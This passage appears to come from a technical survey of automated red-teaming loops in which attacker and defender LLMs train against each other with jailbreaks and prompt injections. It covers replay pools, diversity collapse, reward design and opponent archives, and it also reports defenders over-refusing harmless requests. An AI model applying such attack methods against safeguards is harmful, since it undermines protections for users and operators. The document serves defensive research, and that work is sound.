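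The results also depend on the judge. The WildJailbreak figures come from Qwen3Guard, the guard model that also supplied the training rewards. When Yu and colleagues rescored the full system with WildGuard and GPT-4o, which had no part in training, its ASR rose to 25.7% under both. MAGIC's ASR was 46.7% under WildGuard but 26.2% under GPT-4o. The full system's lead over MAGIC therefore shrinks from 13 points under Qwen3Guard to half a point under GPT-4o, and the ablations may be just as sensitive to the choice of judge.

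DACE's own cross-play results agree with the replay test. No attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time (six of 320 requests) against a defender from a later round, and the rates for attackers and defenders from the same round stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%. This rules out a large return of old attacks as HarmBench measures them, but moderate forgetting would be hard to see with rates so close to zero. DACE has no matching table for a run without the pool, so the results cannot show that replay kept old attacks from returning.

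On the 600 requests used in the transfer test, the untrained attacker got past the final DACE defender 10.33% of the time, while the fully trained DACE attacker succeeded 5.33% of the time. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a strong defence. The result may also mean that the defender has adapted to the style of trained attackers and is weaker against plainer rewrites. Replaying old attacks from the loop would not reveal that weakness, because they share the style.

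### Forgetting scores and refusals

A defender that refuses everything never forgets an attack, so a forgetting score should be paired with a check on harmless requests. The pool in DACE did not cause extra refusals. Without it, the defender answered 90% of harmless but suspicious-looking questions instead of 94%, and its general helpfulness score was also lower. This may be because Yu and colleagues also count a needless refusal as a successful attack, so the pool may bring back harmless requests that the defender once wrongly refused.

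The MAGIC experiments show that attack scores alone can mislead. When Wen and colleagues froze the attacker and trained only the defender, the ASR on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, better than the full method's 19.8%. But this defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless questions, compared with 94.5% for the full method. Another variant, in which the defender trained on plain harmful requests without an attacker, also reached 12.7% but answered about half of the harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. Replaying old attacks would have made both variants look good. An operator should therefore also store harmless requests from earlier rounds, especially those that an earlier defence wrongly blocked.

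### Memory outside the defence prompt

A defence prompt has limited room, so some systems store past experience outside it. EvoSafety, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, keeps a bank of old attack prompts. When a request arrives, the system looks up the two most similar attacks and gives them to a small defence model, which writes a short safety text for that request. In Steer mode, the system puts this text before the request to make the main model more careful. In Guard mode, it uses the text to predict whether the main model would refuse the request, and blocks the request if it predicts a refusal.

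A new attack added to the bank can affect the next request without retraining. The model that reads the bank must first be trained, so EvoSafety is not a pure prompt loop. Zhang and colleagues report that Guard mode stopped 99.61% of attacks overall and 98.83% of unseen ones. These figures measure the trained model and its memory together, so they do not measure how much a larger bank would add.

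Such a bank can keep every attack, but an old attack only helps if the search finds it. If an attacker rewords an old attack, the two closest entries may be about something else, and the system then behaves as if it had forgotten the attack, even though it is still stored. Showing stored attacks to the defence model also carries some risk, because they are hostile instructions written to influence a model that reads them.

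The evidence on false alarms is thinner. Zhang and colleagues found that a defence model trained only on harmful requests could learn to give a generic refusal to any input, so they added harmless requests from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested general ability on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These questions look little like attacks, so a system could do well on them and still block a bank customer who asks how invoice fraud works.

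EvoDefense, by Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), repairs its defence while handling a single request. If a classifier judges the request unsafe, a guard model writes a defence prompt that summarises the task, names the risks and tells the main model how to respond. Another LLM scores the answer from 1 to 10. If the score is low, the guard model revises the prompt using its recent failures. The system also saves each attempt, its score and a note on what to improve.

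Li and colleagues use the saved lessons to train the guard model but leave them out at test time, when the guard sees only its failures on the current request. The guard can therefore carry what it learned from one attack to the next only in its weights, and it can forget this as any model can. Without retraining, EvoDefense adds several attempts at the same request, and each attempt requires a call to the guard, the main model and the scorer. For one strong automated attack on HarmBench, Li and colleagues report a fall in ASR from 29.4% to 8.4% on Gemini-3-flash, and from 43.4% to 6.2% on a small Llama model. Their tests with attacks written in advance used a single round of defence to save money, so they do not show what the repeated attempts contribute.

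The classifier also sets EvoDefense's balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Any request it judges harmless goes straight to the main model. The defence therefore cannot spoil the answer to a harmless request that passes, but an attack that passes meets no defence, however many lessons the system has stored. If the classifier flags a harmless request, the main model sees only the guard's summary, which may leave out something the user needed. An operator who uses either kind of store should therefore replay old attacks through the whole system, including the search or classifier in front of the store, and should reword some of them first.

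## When a round no longer teaches either side

Replaying old attacks can stop a defender from forgetting what it has learned, but it gives neither side anything new to learn. A round can teach nothing for two reasons. One is disengagement, in which every attack fails or every attack succeeds. The other is narrowing, in which the attacker keeps sending the same kind of attack.

### How often every attempt ends the same way

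Suppose the attacker makes G independent attempts at one task, and each succeeds with probability p. The chance that all the outcomes agree is the chance that all succeed plus the chance that all fail:

P(all agree) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 19% | 3% |
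| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.02 | 85% | 72% | 52% |

The formula is symmetric, so an attacker that succeeds 98% of the time produces uniform results as often as one that succeeds 2% of the time. At these extremes, adding attempts reduces the chance of a uniform result slowly. At a 2% success rate, it takes 114 attempts per task to bring that chance below 10%.

An average success rate can hide the problem. If the attacker always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is 0.5, but no task gives a mixed result. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the share of mixed results in three training runs with 16 attempts per harmful request. The median success rate rose from 0.042 early in training to 0.401 at the end, and the share of requests with mixed results rose from 39% to 89%. If all requests had been equally hard,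 the formula would have given shares of about 50% and more than 99.9%. An operator should therefore count uniform results task by task instead of inferring them from the overall success rate.

### What identical scores do to weight training

Many weight-training loops use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The credit for each attempt, called its advantage, is

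A = (own reward − group average) / group standard deviation

With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, a single success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. At a success rate of 0.02, about 85% of tasks contribute nothing and 93% of the rest contain exactly one success, so the update depends heavily on a few lucky attempts.

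*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a defender on six responses per prompt. Before training, the model nearly always refused plain harmful requests and nearly always complied with disguised versions written by an attacker model. Complying with a harmful request earned 0, and refusing earned at least 0.55 plus a bonus for quality. When all six responses complied with a disguised request, they all earned 0, so the defender couldn't learn from them to refuse it.

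Markasserithodi and colleagues say the signal was close to zero for the plain requests too. But six refusals of different quality still receive different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. The model could therefore still learn from those prompts to word its refusals better, though that was not the skill it lacked.

The defender still went from refusing none of the disguised requests to refusing 48%. To make this improvement more reliable, the team sampled many answers at a high randomness setting, kept the best refusal for each request, and trained the defender to imitate it. If none of the answers was a refusal, another LLM supplied one, so the method works even when the defender never succeeds on its own.

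### What they do to a prompt optimiser

A prompt optimiser can learn by showing an LLM some attempts that worked and some that failed, asking what separates them, and rewriting the prompt accordingly. This comparison is impossible when every attempt in a batch has the same outcome. If a batch has eight independent attacks, each with a 0.02 chance of success, about 85% of batches (0.98⁸) will contain no successful attack, leaving the attacker no success to study and the defender no breach to repair.

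In weight training, zero advantages leave the weights unchanged apart from any regularising terms, but a prompt loop may keep editing the prompt without evidence. If all the edited versions also score zero, a tie-break decides which one survives, so over many rounds the prompt can drift and lose useful rules.

As simple precautions, the loop can skip the rewrite when all the outcomes are the same and keep the current prompt unless a new one scores strictly better. Tava's training runs similarly skipped an attacker update if fewer than 64 attacks provided a learning signal.

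A nearly uniform batch is not much better, because a difference of one or two breaches is too small to rank two defences reliably.

Unlike GRPO, which compares attempts only within a group, a prompt optimiser can still compare a successful attack from an earlier round with the current round's failures. The old attack beat an older defence, though, so rerunning it against the current defence before making the comparison shows whether the difference lies in the attack or in the defence.

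### CoDeL with one side frozen

*CoDeL* includes experiments that freeze one side at a time. Its defender updates its weights while its attacker only searches over text, so the results come from a mix of the two kinds of loop.

The attacker's search is a tree whose branches specify when the injection appears, which type of attack it uses and how the text reads. It chooses the branch with the highest value of

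(share of attacks that succeeded) × (average delay) + C × √(ln N_parent / N_branch)

Here N counts visits and C sets how much the search favours rarely visited branches. The delay measures how long the agent carries on normally between reading the injection and acting on it. If no attack succeeds, the first term is zero on every branch and the search tries the branches it has visited least. The search then has no direction, but it still produces different attacks, which is better than rewriting the same text without evidence. An attack that works immediately has a delay of zero, so it adds nothing to the first term either.

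| Setup | Attack success rate at the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.294 | 0.032 after ten rounds |
| Fixed set of attacks, defender learns | 0.404 | 0.045 within three rounds, then slowly down to 0.000 |
| Frozen defender, attacker learns | 0.273 | 0.662 |

The fixed attacks soon produced few or no breaches. At a success rate of 0.045, eight attempts at a task would all fail 69% of the time, and at zero the defender has no breaches to learn from. With both sides learning, the rate fell more slowly because the attacker kept finding new openings, but it still ended at 0.032, where eight attempts would all fail 77% of the time.

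The extra rounds seemed to improve the defence. On AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with injections, the defender trained on fixed attacks had an ASR of 9.7% and completed 76.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 4.2% and 83.1% for the full method. The fixed-attack defender had reached an ASR of zero in its own training run, mostly because it had learned to resist the fixed attacks.

The frozen-defender run shows that the attacker could improve against a target it could sometimes beat. Without the reward for delay, its success rate levelled off near 0.510 instead of 0.662. The three runs started from different success rates, so a comparison of their speeds is only rough.

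### An attacker that repeats itself

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to find prompt injections and jailbreaks, against defender models that trained at the same time. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Narrowing was also more likely when the defender was kept fixed, and the resulting attacker did well against that defender but worse against others. The paper reports no measure of attack variety for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

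Tava measured attack diversity in three runs. An attacker with 14 billion parameters was trained with GRPO on a reward that depended only on success, while a smaller defender learned from the attacks that got through. Tava converted each attack into a vector that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between attacks written for the same request. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's average gives the share of diversity retained.

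After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three attackers retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their original diversity. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from almost nothing to 0.85, 0.58 and 0.77. Attacks that framed the request as fiction or a thought experiment made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three.

The decline in diversity took time to appear. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and none of the checks at rounds 4 and 8 met Tava's criterion for a clear loss. An operator who checked only at round 4 could easily have missed the decline.

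Some of the fall occurred because attacks got longer, and longer texts tended to lie closer together on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also looked at late results before deciding when to stop, which makes the reported margins of error somewhat too narrow.

### Six possible causes of narrowing

In a follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause with three new runs. One trained both sides, one froze the defender, and one trained both sides but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change. An iteration is one attacker update, and the defender updated after every second iteration in the two runs that trained it.

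| | Both sides train | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Share of attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.163 |
| Share of attacks that succeed, iteration 24 | 0.837 | 0.673 | 0.534 |

Tava compared six candidate causes with these runs and with records from the earlier three.

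| Candidate cause | Main evidence | Tava's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The defender closes off most kinds of attack | The attacker also narrowed against a frozen defender | Not required, but may affect timing |
| Some attacks work better than others from the outset | Attacks most similar to an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 points more often, in every run | Present, for unknown reasons |
| The reward reinforces whatever succeeds | Successful attacks were more alike than the rest from the first iteration | Fits the records, but untested |
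| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks closely matched the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates trap the attacker | The half-rate attacker made only small updates and still narrowed | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The diversity measure reacts to length | Adjusting for length removed part of the fall | Explains part |

Each of the three setups had only one run, and using the same random seed did not make the runs match. The run that trained both sides and the frozen-defender run had the same settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, but their diversity scores already differed by 0.16 by then.

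The attacker narrowed against a frozen defender, so narrowing does not require a changing defender. It also narrowed in the half-rate run, so it does not require large updates either. One run is enough to show that a condition is unnecessary, but it is much weaker evidence of how large or fast an effect is. Tava estimates that defender updates delayed narrowing by about six iterations. At iteration 12, the four available runs with a learning defender had retained 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.891 of their diversity, against 0.496 for the frozen-defender run. If runs are normally distributed, there is about an 8% chance that a fifth run with a learning defender would land at least as far from the average as the frozen-defender run did. The delay is plausible but not established, and by iteration 24 the two setups had almost the same diversity.

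The half-rate attacker kept more diversity partly because it had learned less. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average diversity was 0.75 in the half-rate run and 0.93 in the normal-rate run. Each average comes from one to four checkpoints, but they give no reason to think that slower learning preserves more diversity at a given level of success.

Tava's most likely explanation combines two of the candidates. Some attacks start with an advantage, and a reward for success alone then makes the attacker produce more of them. One could test this by changing the reward, for instance by rewarding variety as DACE's coverage reward does, and checking whether the attacks stay diverse at the same success rate.

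A prompt loop has no learning rate or limit on training rows, but it can also select attacks by score. Even before training, the attacker's successful attacks were more alike than its attacks as a whole. A prompt loop that keeps only its top-scoring attacks would probably lose variety for the same reason.

The study also shows how an operator could miss narrowing. Late in the run that trained both sides, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words, but a measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed because the rest of the text still varied. Counting types of attack can also mislead. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of types became more even while attacks of the same type moved closer together in meaning.

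### More successes, worse attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their attack-and-defence cycle three times and tested the attacker on two sets of 100 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the target didn't refuse. They also rated how convincing and specific each answer was, and combined those ratings with refusals into a single score from 0 to 1.

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
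|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| How convincing the answers were, out of 5 | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Combined score | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The attacker's success rate rose, but the average quality of an unrefused answer, calculated by dividing the combined score by the success rate, fell from about 0.92 to 0.29. The attacker was increasingly getting replies that contained little of what it had asked for.

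Such a loop still seems to give the defender plenty of breaches to learn from. But if the loop counts every unrefused reply as a breach, the defender learns to refuse requests whose answers did little harm. Storing an attack only if the answer passes a quality threshold would prevent this.

Narrow attacks can also produce a narrow or overcautious defence. For comparison, the team trained a defender on attacks from PAIR, a method in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a refused request. That defender cut the combined score by 87% on ordinary harmful requests rewritten by PAIR, but made almost no difference against attacks that use persuasion. The defender trained on the learned attacker's output cut the score by only 28% against PAIR, but by 49% against persuasion attacks.

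That attacker also relied largely on one style, fictional framing. After the first cycle, its defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it complied with only 8% of harmless questions about violence in games and stories. It seems to have learned to refuse requests that involve fiction as well as harmful ones.

### Partial credit

The most direct remedy for uniform scores is a finer scale, such as the graded leak score that Deep and colleagues used. Wallace and colleagues often let their attacker see how likely the defender was to produce each token. An attacker could use this to tell when a failed attempt had made the action it wanted more likely.

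*Learning to Attack and Defend* scores every turn of a conversation, so an attacker can learn which message started to work. It also scores the attacker's prompts on whether they follow the intended strategy, stay on the objective and make sense. This second score still varies when the defender refuses everything, so training continues, but the attacker then learns to write coherent prompts of the requested type, which may never get past the defence.

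*CHASE* avoids this by multiplying the parts of its reward, so that a refusal makes the whole product zero. The attacker gets no credit for a well-written failure, but when the defender refuses every attempt, all the rewards are zero again. An operator could use the partial score while almost no attacks succeed and switch to the stricter one once a fair share do.

The defender's reward can also lose detail when it combines several aims, such as *CoDeL*'s separate points for resisting the injection and advancing the user's task. Suppose that two of four answers resist the attack and advance the task, a third resists but makes no progress, and the fourth obeys the attack and makes no progress. Adding *CoDeL*'s points before computing advantages gives 0.67 to each answer that resists and advances the task, and 0.38 to the one that only resists. These values are close because the penalty for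 obeying is so large. Computing an advantage for each aim first and then adding them gives 1.58 and −0.42.

*CoDeL* adds the advantages in this way and then rescales them across the batch. Using ordinary GRPO instead raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.2% to 11.0% and lowered benign utility from 77.9% to 72.7%. The equivalent for a prompt optimiser is to give the LLM a separate score for each aim instead of a single total.

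### Scoring attacks that the defence blocked

If a filter blocks ten attacks before they reach the target model, the log shows ten identical failures. In ACEA, Shen and colleagues recover some of the lost information by scoring the undelivered replies. The attacker's score is the harm in the raw reply, and the defender's is the amount of harm the defence removed. A blocked attack that would have produced a harm score of 0.6 therefore gives both sides 0.6, while a harmless attempt gives both sides zero.

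From this score, the attacker can learn which blocked attacks would have worked on an undefended target, but not how to get past the filter. An attacker that follows the score alone could write ever stronger attacks that the filter blocks every time, so the score works better as a supplement to the success rate.

It also fails if the target refuses on its own, because the withheld reply is then harmless too. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacker and their weakest defence on four target models, and the attack success rates were 13%, 0%, 3% and 70%. The first model's rate was about the same, 10%, when it was given the most permissive instructions. When the target's own refusals cause the stall, changing its instructions may do little, and training against a more compliant model may be the only way to get a signal. The operator would then have to retest the resulting defence on the model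 in use.

These figures are noisy. Three runs of one pairing gave 20%, 0% and 20%. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Shen and colleagues leave a systematic study of their improvement loop to later work, so the case for scoring blocked attacks rests mainly on the reasoning.

### Training against several defenders

Testing attacks against defences of different strengths makes it less likely that every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If attacks succeed 2% of the time against a single defence, four attempts will all fail 92% of the time. If the attacker instead makes one attempt against each of four defences, with attack success rates of 2%, 10%, 30% and 60%, all four fail only 25% of the time. A prompt loop can add defenders easily because each one is just another prompt. However, most of the information then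 concerns the weaker defences, and a trick that beats them may be useless against the strongest.

Using several defenders may also reduce narrowing if they have different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did this after their single-defender experiments, and Pahwa and colleagues trained whole populations for a similar reason. The OpenAI team trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders.

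That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the team reports no matching test for an attacker trained against one defender. An attacker can also specialise by defender while still sending each one a single kind of attack. In a prompt loop, four defence prompts that paraphrase each other would probably add little.

### Letting the attacker train first

A new attacker may be too weak to teach the defender anything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* therefore trains the attacker alone, first on single messages and then on conversations, before the two sides alternate, with the stated aim of stopping the defender from dominating. *CoDeL* shows how much an attacker can gain this way, as the attacker's success rate more than doubled in a run with the defender frozen.

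The other evidence suggests keeping this phase short. Tava's attacker lost half its diversity after twelve iterations against a frozen defender, and Wallace and colleagues also saw attacks narrow more when only the attacker learned. However, *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attack diversity collapsed even when both sides trained with GRPO, and two recent techniques meant to preserve variety did not fix this.

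An attacker can also become so strong that the defender always fails. In a prompt loop, a sensible rule would be to let the attacker rewrite its prompts until about 20% to 50% of attempts succeed, and only then start updating the defence. At a 20% success rate, eight attempts all have the same outcome 17% of the time, compared with 85% at a 2% success rate.

### Rewarding less than total victory

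Cartlidge and Bullock, whose work on CIAO plots appeared earlier, proposed a remedy that changes what the stronger side aims for. They took the idea from biology, where a parasite that kills every host may leave itself nowhere to live. Let x be an attacker's score as a share of the best attacker's score, and let v set the preferred level of success, which they called virulence. The attacker's fitness is

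f(x) = 2x/v − (x/v)²

An attacker's fitness is highest when x, its score as a fraction of the best attacker's score, equals v. With v = 1, the best attacker has the highest fitness, as usual. With v = 0.75, an attacker with three quarters of the best score has a fitness of 1, while the best attacker and an attacker with half the best score both have 0.89. Selection therefore stops favouring attackers that win every match, so the defenders still get some results to learn from.

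Cartlidge and Bullock found that this could prevent disengagement in both simple and more complex problems. Their experiments used conventional evolutionary algorithms, so they don't show how well it would work with LLMs. The rule also has to act early, because once every attacker wins every match, each has x = 1 and they all get the same fitness again. When all the attackers are weak, the rule still passes over the best of them, which slows the side that most needs to improve.

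A prompt loop could apply this idea when choosing which attack the defender trains on. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time gives the same result on every attempt in under 2% of batches of eight, while one that succeeds 98% of the time does so in 85%. The defender can therefore often learn more from the weaker attack. The stronger attack should stay in the set used to test the defence, because a real attacker has no reason to use a weaker one.

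## Choosing which past opponents to keep and play

A replay pool stores the text of an attack, while an opponent archive stores the attacker that wrote it. In a prompt loop, archiving an attacker means saving its prompt or skill library and its model's name and settings. The difference matters once the defence changes. If a new rule blocks an injection with forged payment details, replaying the stored text will fail every time, but a stored attacker can respond to the refusal by trying a split transfer instead.

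### What the ability to respond adds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a small test on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker without that history won none of 36, although it had the same limit of 15 attempts.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind EvoSafety, found a smaller effect in a larger test. Their paper, *CoER*, describes a weight-training loop for agents that face indirect prompt injection. They tested the trained attacker against an untrained agent on 1,187 cases, allowing up to three injections per task. The attacker succeeded 38.8% of the time with full feedback and 29.6% of the time when it had no record of the agent's actions or its own earlier attempts, so about three quarters of its success did not depend on feedback. An archive should still find openings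 that a replay pool misses, but the number will depend on how well the stored attackers use feedback.

Saved attackers need a limit on how far they can adapt. Given enough attempts, ten saved attackers built on the same model may all arrive at the same attack. Letting each one adapt for a few attempts and then resetting it to its saved text helps keep them distinct.

The archive should also record whether a saved defender has memory of earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against defenders without this memory and 31.5% against defenders with it.

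### Which versions to keep

Keeping every version is the simplest rule, and text takes up almost no space, but the matches cost money. Over 20 rounds, playing each new defence against every attacker so far takes 210 pairings, compared with 20 if each defence plays only the latest attacker.

Kumar and colleagues point out that each new opponent also has less influence as the history grows. If 20 attackers count equally, a new one that succeeds 90% of the time adds only 4.5 percentage points to the average success rate. A candidate defence that fails to stop it can still be selected because of small gains against the others.

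Keeping only the last K versions holds the computation per round steady, but an attack that returns after more than K rounds will be new to the defender again. The operator rarely knows in advance how long a cycle will be. One compromise is to keep versions from roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds ago, so that five opponents span about 16 rounds.

Another option is to keep the strongest versions. Their original scores are a poor measure of strength, because an early attacker may have scored well only against a weak early defence, so the operator has to rerun all the candidates against the same defences. Even then, the top five may be slight variations of one attack.

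Keeping one version per type avoids such duplicates. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, tried this with an LLM that writes code for both sides of a contest. In one contest, Gandalf, the attacker tries to extract a password from another LLM and the defender tries to protect it. They convert each new program into a vector and find its nearest neighbours in the archive, and then an LLM judges whether the program is new. If so, it joins the archive; otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour, and only the better one stays.

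Dharna and colleagues rate this method best overall. But an archive was not essential for good results in a pursuit game, where both this method and a simpler one that kept only the newest program on each side beat strong human designs.

The vectors describe a program's text, which may not reflect how it behaves. Kumar and colleagues found that programs from separate runs grew more alike in their results against human-written opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. An archive of prompts sorted by wording could likewise fill with differently worded versions of one strategy. Sorting attacks by the defences they beat, and defences by the attacks they stop, would be safer. The rows and columns of a cross-play table already contain this information.

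There is some evidence that different attackers find different weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the best single attacker found 15, 16 and 24 successful cases against three defender models, while three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53. The three attackers also played three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries.

### Which stored versions to play

Suppose the archive holds four attackers, and the current defence has forgotten how to stop the oldest. The table shows how four rules would divide 100 matches among them. Recency weighting gives each attacker half as many matches as the next newer one, and difficulty weighting gives each attacker a share proportional to its success rate.

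| Stored attacker | Success rate now | Uniform | By recency | By difficulty | Worst case only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.60 | 25 | 7 | 64 | 100 |
| Second | 0.02 | 25 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0.02 | 25 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Newest | 0.30 | 25 | 53 | 32 | 0 |

Uniform play uses half the matches on attackers that the defence already stops, and this waste usually grows as the archive grows. Weighting by recency gives the most serious weakness only seven matches. Playing only the worst case targets that weakness but leaves out the newest attacker, which still succeeds 30% of the time.

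Difficulty weighting does best here, but it needs current success rates, which take extra matches to measure. It can also use most of its matches on an attacker that wins nearly every time, so the defender's results barely vary. Weighting by the success rate multiplied by the failure rate solves this second problem, because the product is largest when the success rate is 0.5 and close to zero at either extreme.

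Worst-case selection is also the rule most easily misled by a lucky result. If 20 stored attackers each have a true success rate of 0.2 and the operator measures each with ten attempts, there is about a 49% chance that at least one scores 0.5 or higher, and the defender would then play only the top scorer. Rerunning the top few attackers before assigning weights takes little compute and reduces this risk. Giving every stored attacker a small, equal share of play limits the damage if the estimate is still wrong.

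A prompt optimiser also has to decide what to show the LLM that writes the next version. Twenty long prompts and their match records may not fit in its context or may distract it. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote game-playing programs to play against a minimax mix of earlier ones. They showed the model only the opponents with the most weight in the mix, either as source code or as a written summary.

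They tested the method on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written programs. The version given the code of the top five opponents averaged a score of 159.8, and a similar version given summaries averaged 99.3. The summaries may have left out details that the LLM needed.

Hennes and colleagues' most powerful search method averaged only 50.5, although it seemed to lose less badly to its worst opponent. They explain that the minimax mix gives weak opponents little weight, so the search gains little from learning to exploit them. Optimising a defence prompt against such a mix could similarly leave it vulnerable to a crude attack that has dropped out.

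### How FORK chooses opponents

Man and colleagues keep every version of both sides' skill libraries. A table records how often each attacker achieves its harmful goal against each guardrail within five attempts. The procedure computes the minimax mix from this table, adds a small uniform share so that every old version can still be selected, and picks at most three opponents for the next round.

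The table contains only attack success, so a guardrail that rejected everything would get all the weight among the guardrails. FORK also tests each guardrail on harmless tasks with no attacker present, but it passes the results only to the LLM that draws lessons for the next version and doesn't use them to choose opponents. The problem did not arise in the run, where the guardrails completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of the harmless tasks.

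The run was small, with 65 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks and four updates on each side. Even so, playing four attackers against five guardrails, including the starting one, takes up to 6,500 agent runs.

On 474 new scenarios in which an honest user sets the task, FORK cut the attack success rate, averaged over three agents, from 78.4% to 14.1%. The best competing guardrail cut it to 55.0%. FORK's average was 14.1% when the learned skills ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 23.9% when they ran on Qwen3-32B, the guardrail model used in the loop.

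Most of this fall probably came from the fixed base prompt. For one of the three agents, Man and colleagues also tested a guardrail that had only the base prompt and a fixed refusal message, with no learned skills. Attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time with no guardrail, 22.8% with this untrained guardrail and 22.1% with the full system. The learned skills mainly helped the agent complete user tasks under attack, raising the completion rate from 64.0% to 86.1%. The fall from 78.4% to 14.1% is therefore not evidence that the archive helped.

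### What the archive added to FORK

A separate comparison does test the archive. All the versions below explain their refusals and use the same agent, with Qwen3-32B as the guardrail.

| Version | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No learned skills | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained against the starting attacker only | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained against the newest opponent only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
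| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Training against only the latest attacker reduced the success rate by 3.1 points, and full FORK reduced it by 8.2. Latest-only training gave about the same success rate as training against an attacker that never changed. On these figures, an evolving attacker made the guardrail safer only when the loop also kept the attacker's earlier versions.

The evidence is weak, though. With 474 scenarios, the 5.1-point difference between full FORK and latest-only training has a margin of error of about 6 points, if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Both versions were tested on the same scenarios, which should reduce that margin, but each was trained only once, and the margin doesn't include variation between training runs. On AgentDojo, where the attacks are fixed, the success rates were 1.1% and 1.7%.

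Latest-only training also removes both the old opponents and the minimax weighting, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A version that gave every archived opponent equal weight could, but Man and colleagues don't report one. FORK therefore provides modest evidence for keeping old opponents, but no separate evidence for its way of choosing among them.

### How a minimax mix can neglect the newest defence

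The cross-play results from the training run show a weakness in that choice. Man and colleagues report some success rates directly. They also name the strongest attacker against each guardrail, which limits what the unreported rates can be. The table numbers the versions in the order the loop produced them.

| | Guardrail 1 | Guardrail 2 | Guardrail 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 35.9% | at most 35.9% | |
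| Attacker 2 | 37.5% | 31.2% | at least 39.1% |
| Attacker 3 | at least 37.5% | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| Attacker 4 | | at most 35.9% | 39.1% |

Attacker 2 did at least 7.9 points better against guardrail 3 than against guardrail 2. This is forgetting as defined earlier, and it happened even though the loop kept every old attacker. But the difference is only about five tasks. If no other task changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen.

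The minimax mix may explain why the archive did not prevent it. When the loop was building guardrail 3, attacker 3 was the strongest attacker against every guardrail in the archive. If the table used in training had the same figures, the mix put all its weight on attacker 3, the newest attacker, and attacker 2 could be included only through the small uniform share.

By the time the loop built guardrail 4, attackers 2 and 4 both did better than attacker 3 against guardrail 3. The mix would still have put all its weight on attacker 3, because attacker 3 and guardrail 2 were the best replies to each other. The minimax calculation assumes that the defender can use any stored guardrail, so it favours the attackers that threaten the best one. An operator revising the newest guardrail needs to know which attackers threaten that one, so weighting attackers by how well they do against it would be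 more useful. Alternatively, the operator could start the next revision from the best stored guardrail.

Worst-case selection worked better for choosing which guardrail to deploy. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against the starting guardrail to 36.5% against guardrail 1 and 32.7% against guardrail 2, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% for later guardrails. Man and colleagues deployed guardrail 2, which had the lowest average and the lowest worst-case success rate (35.9%). The newest guardrail, from two updates later, did not have a lower average. The choice between guardrails 2 and 3 depended on a few training tasks, but it required no extra testing once the table was complete.

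### History length in Core War

In Digital Red Queen, described earlier, each new Core War program has to beat the last K winners. Kumar and colleagues varied K in runs that started from 96 different human-written programs, which makes this by far the largest test of history length discussed here.

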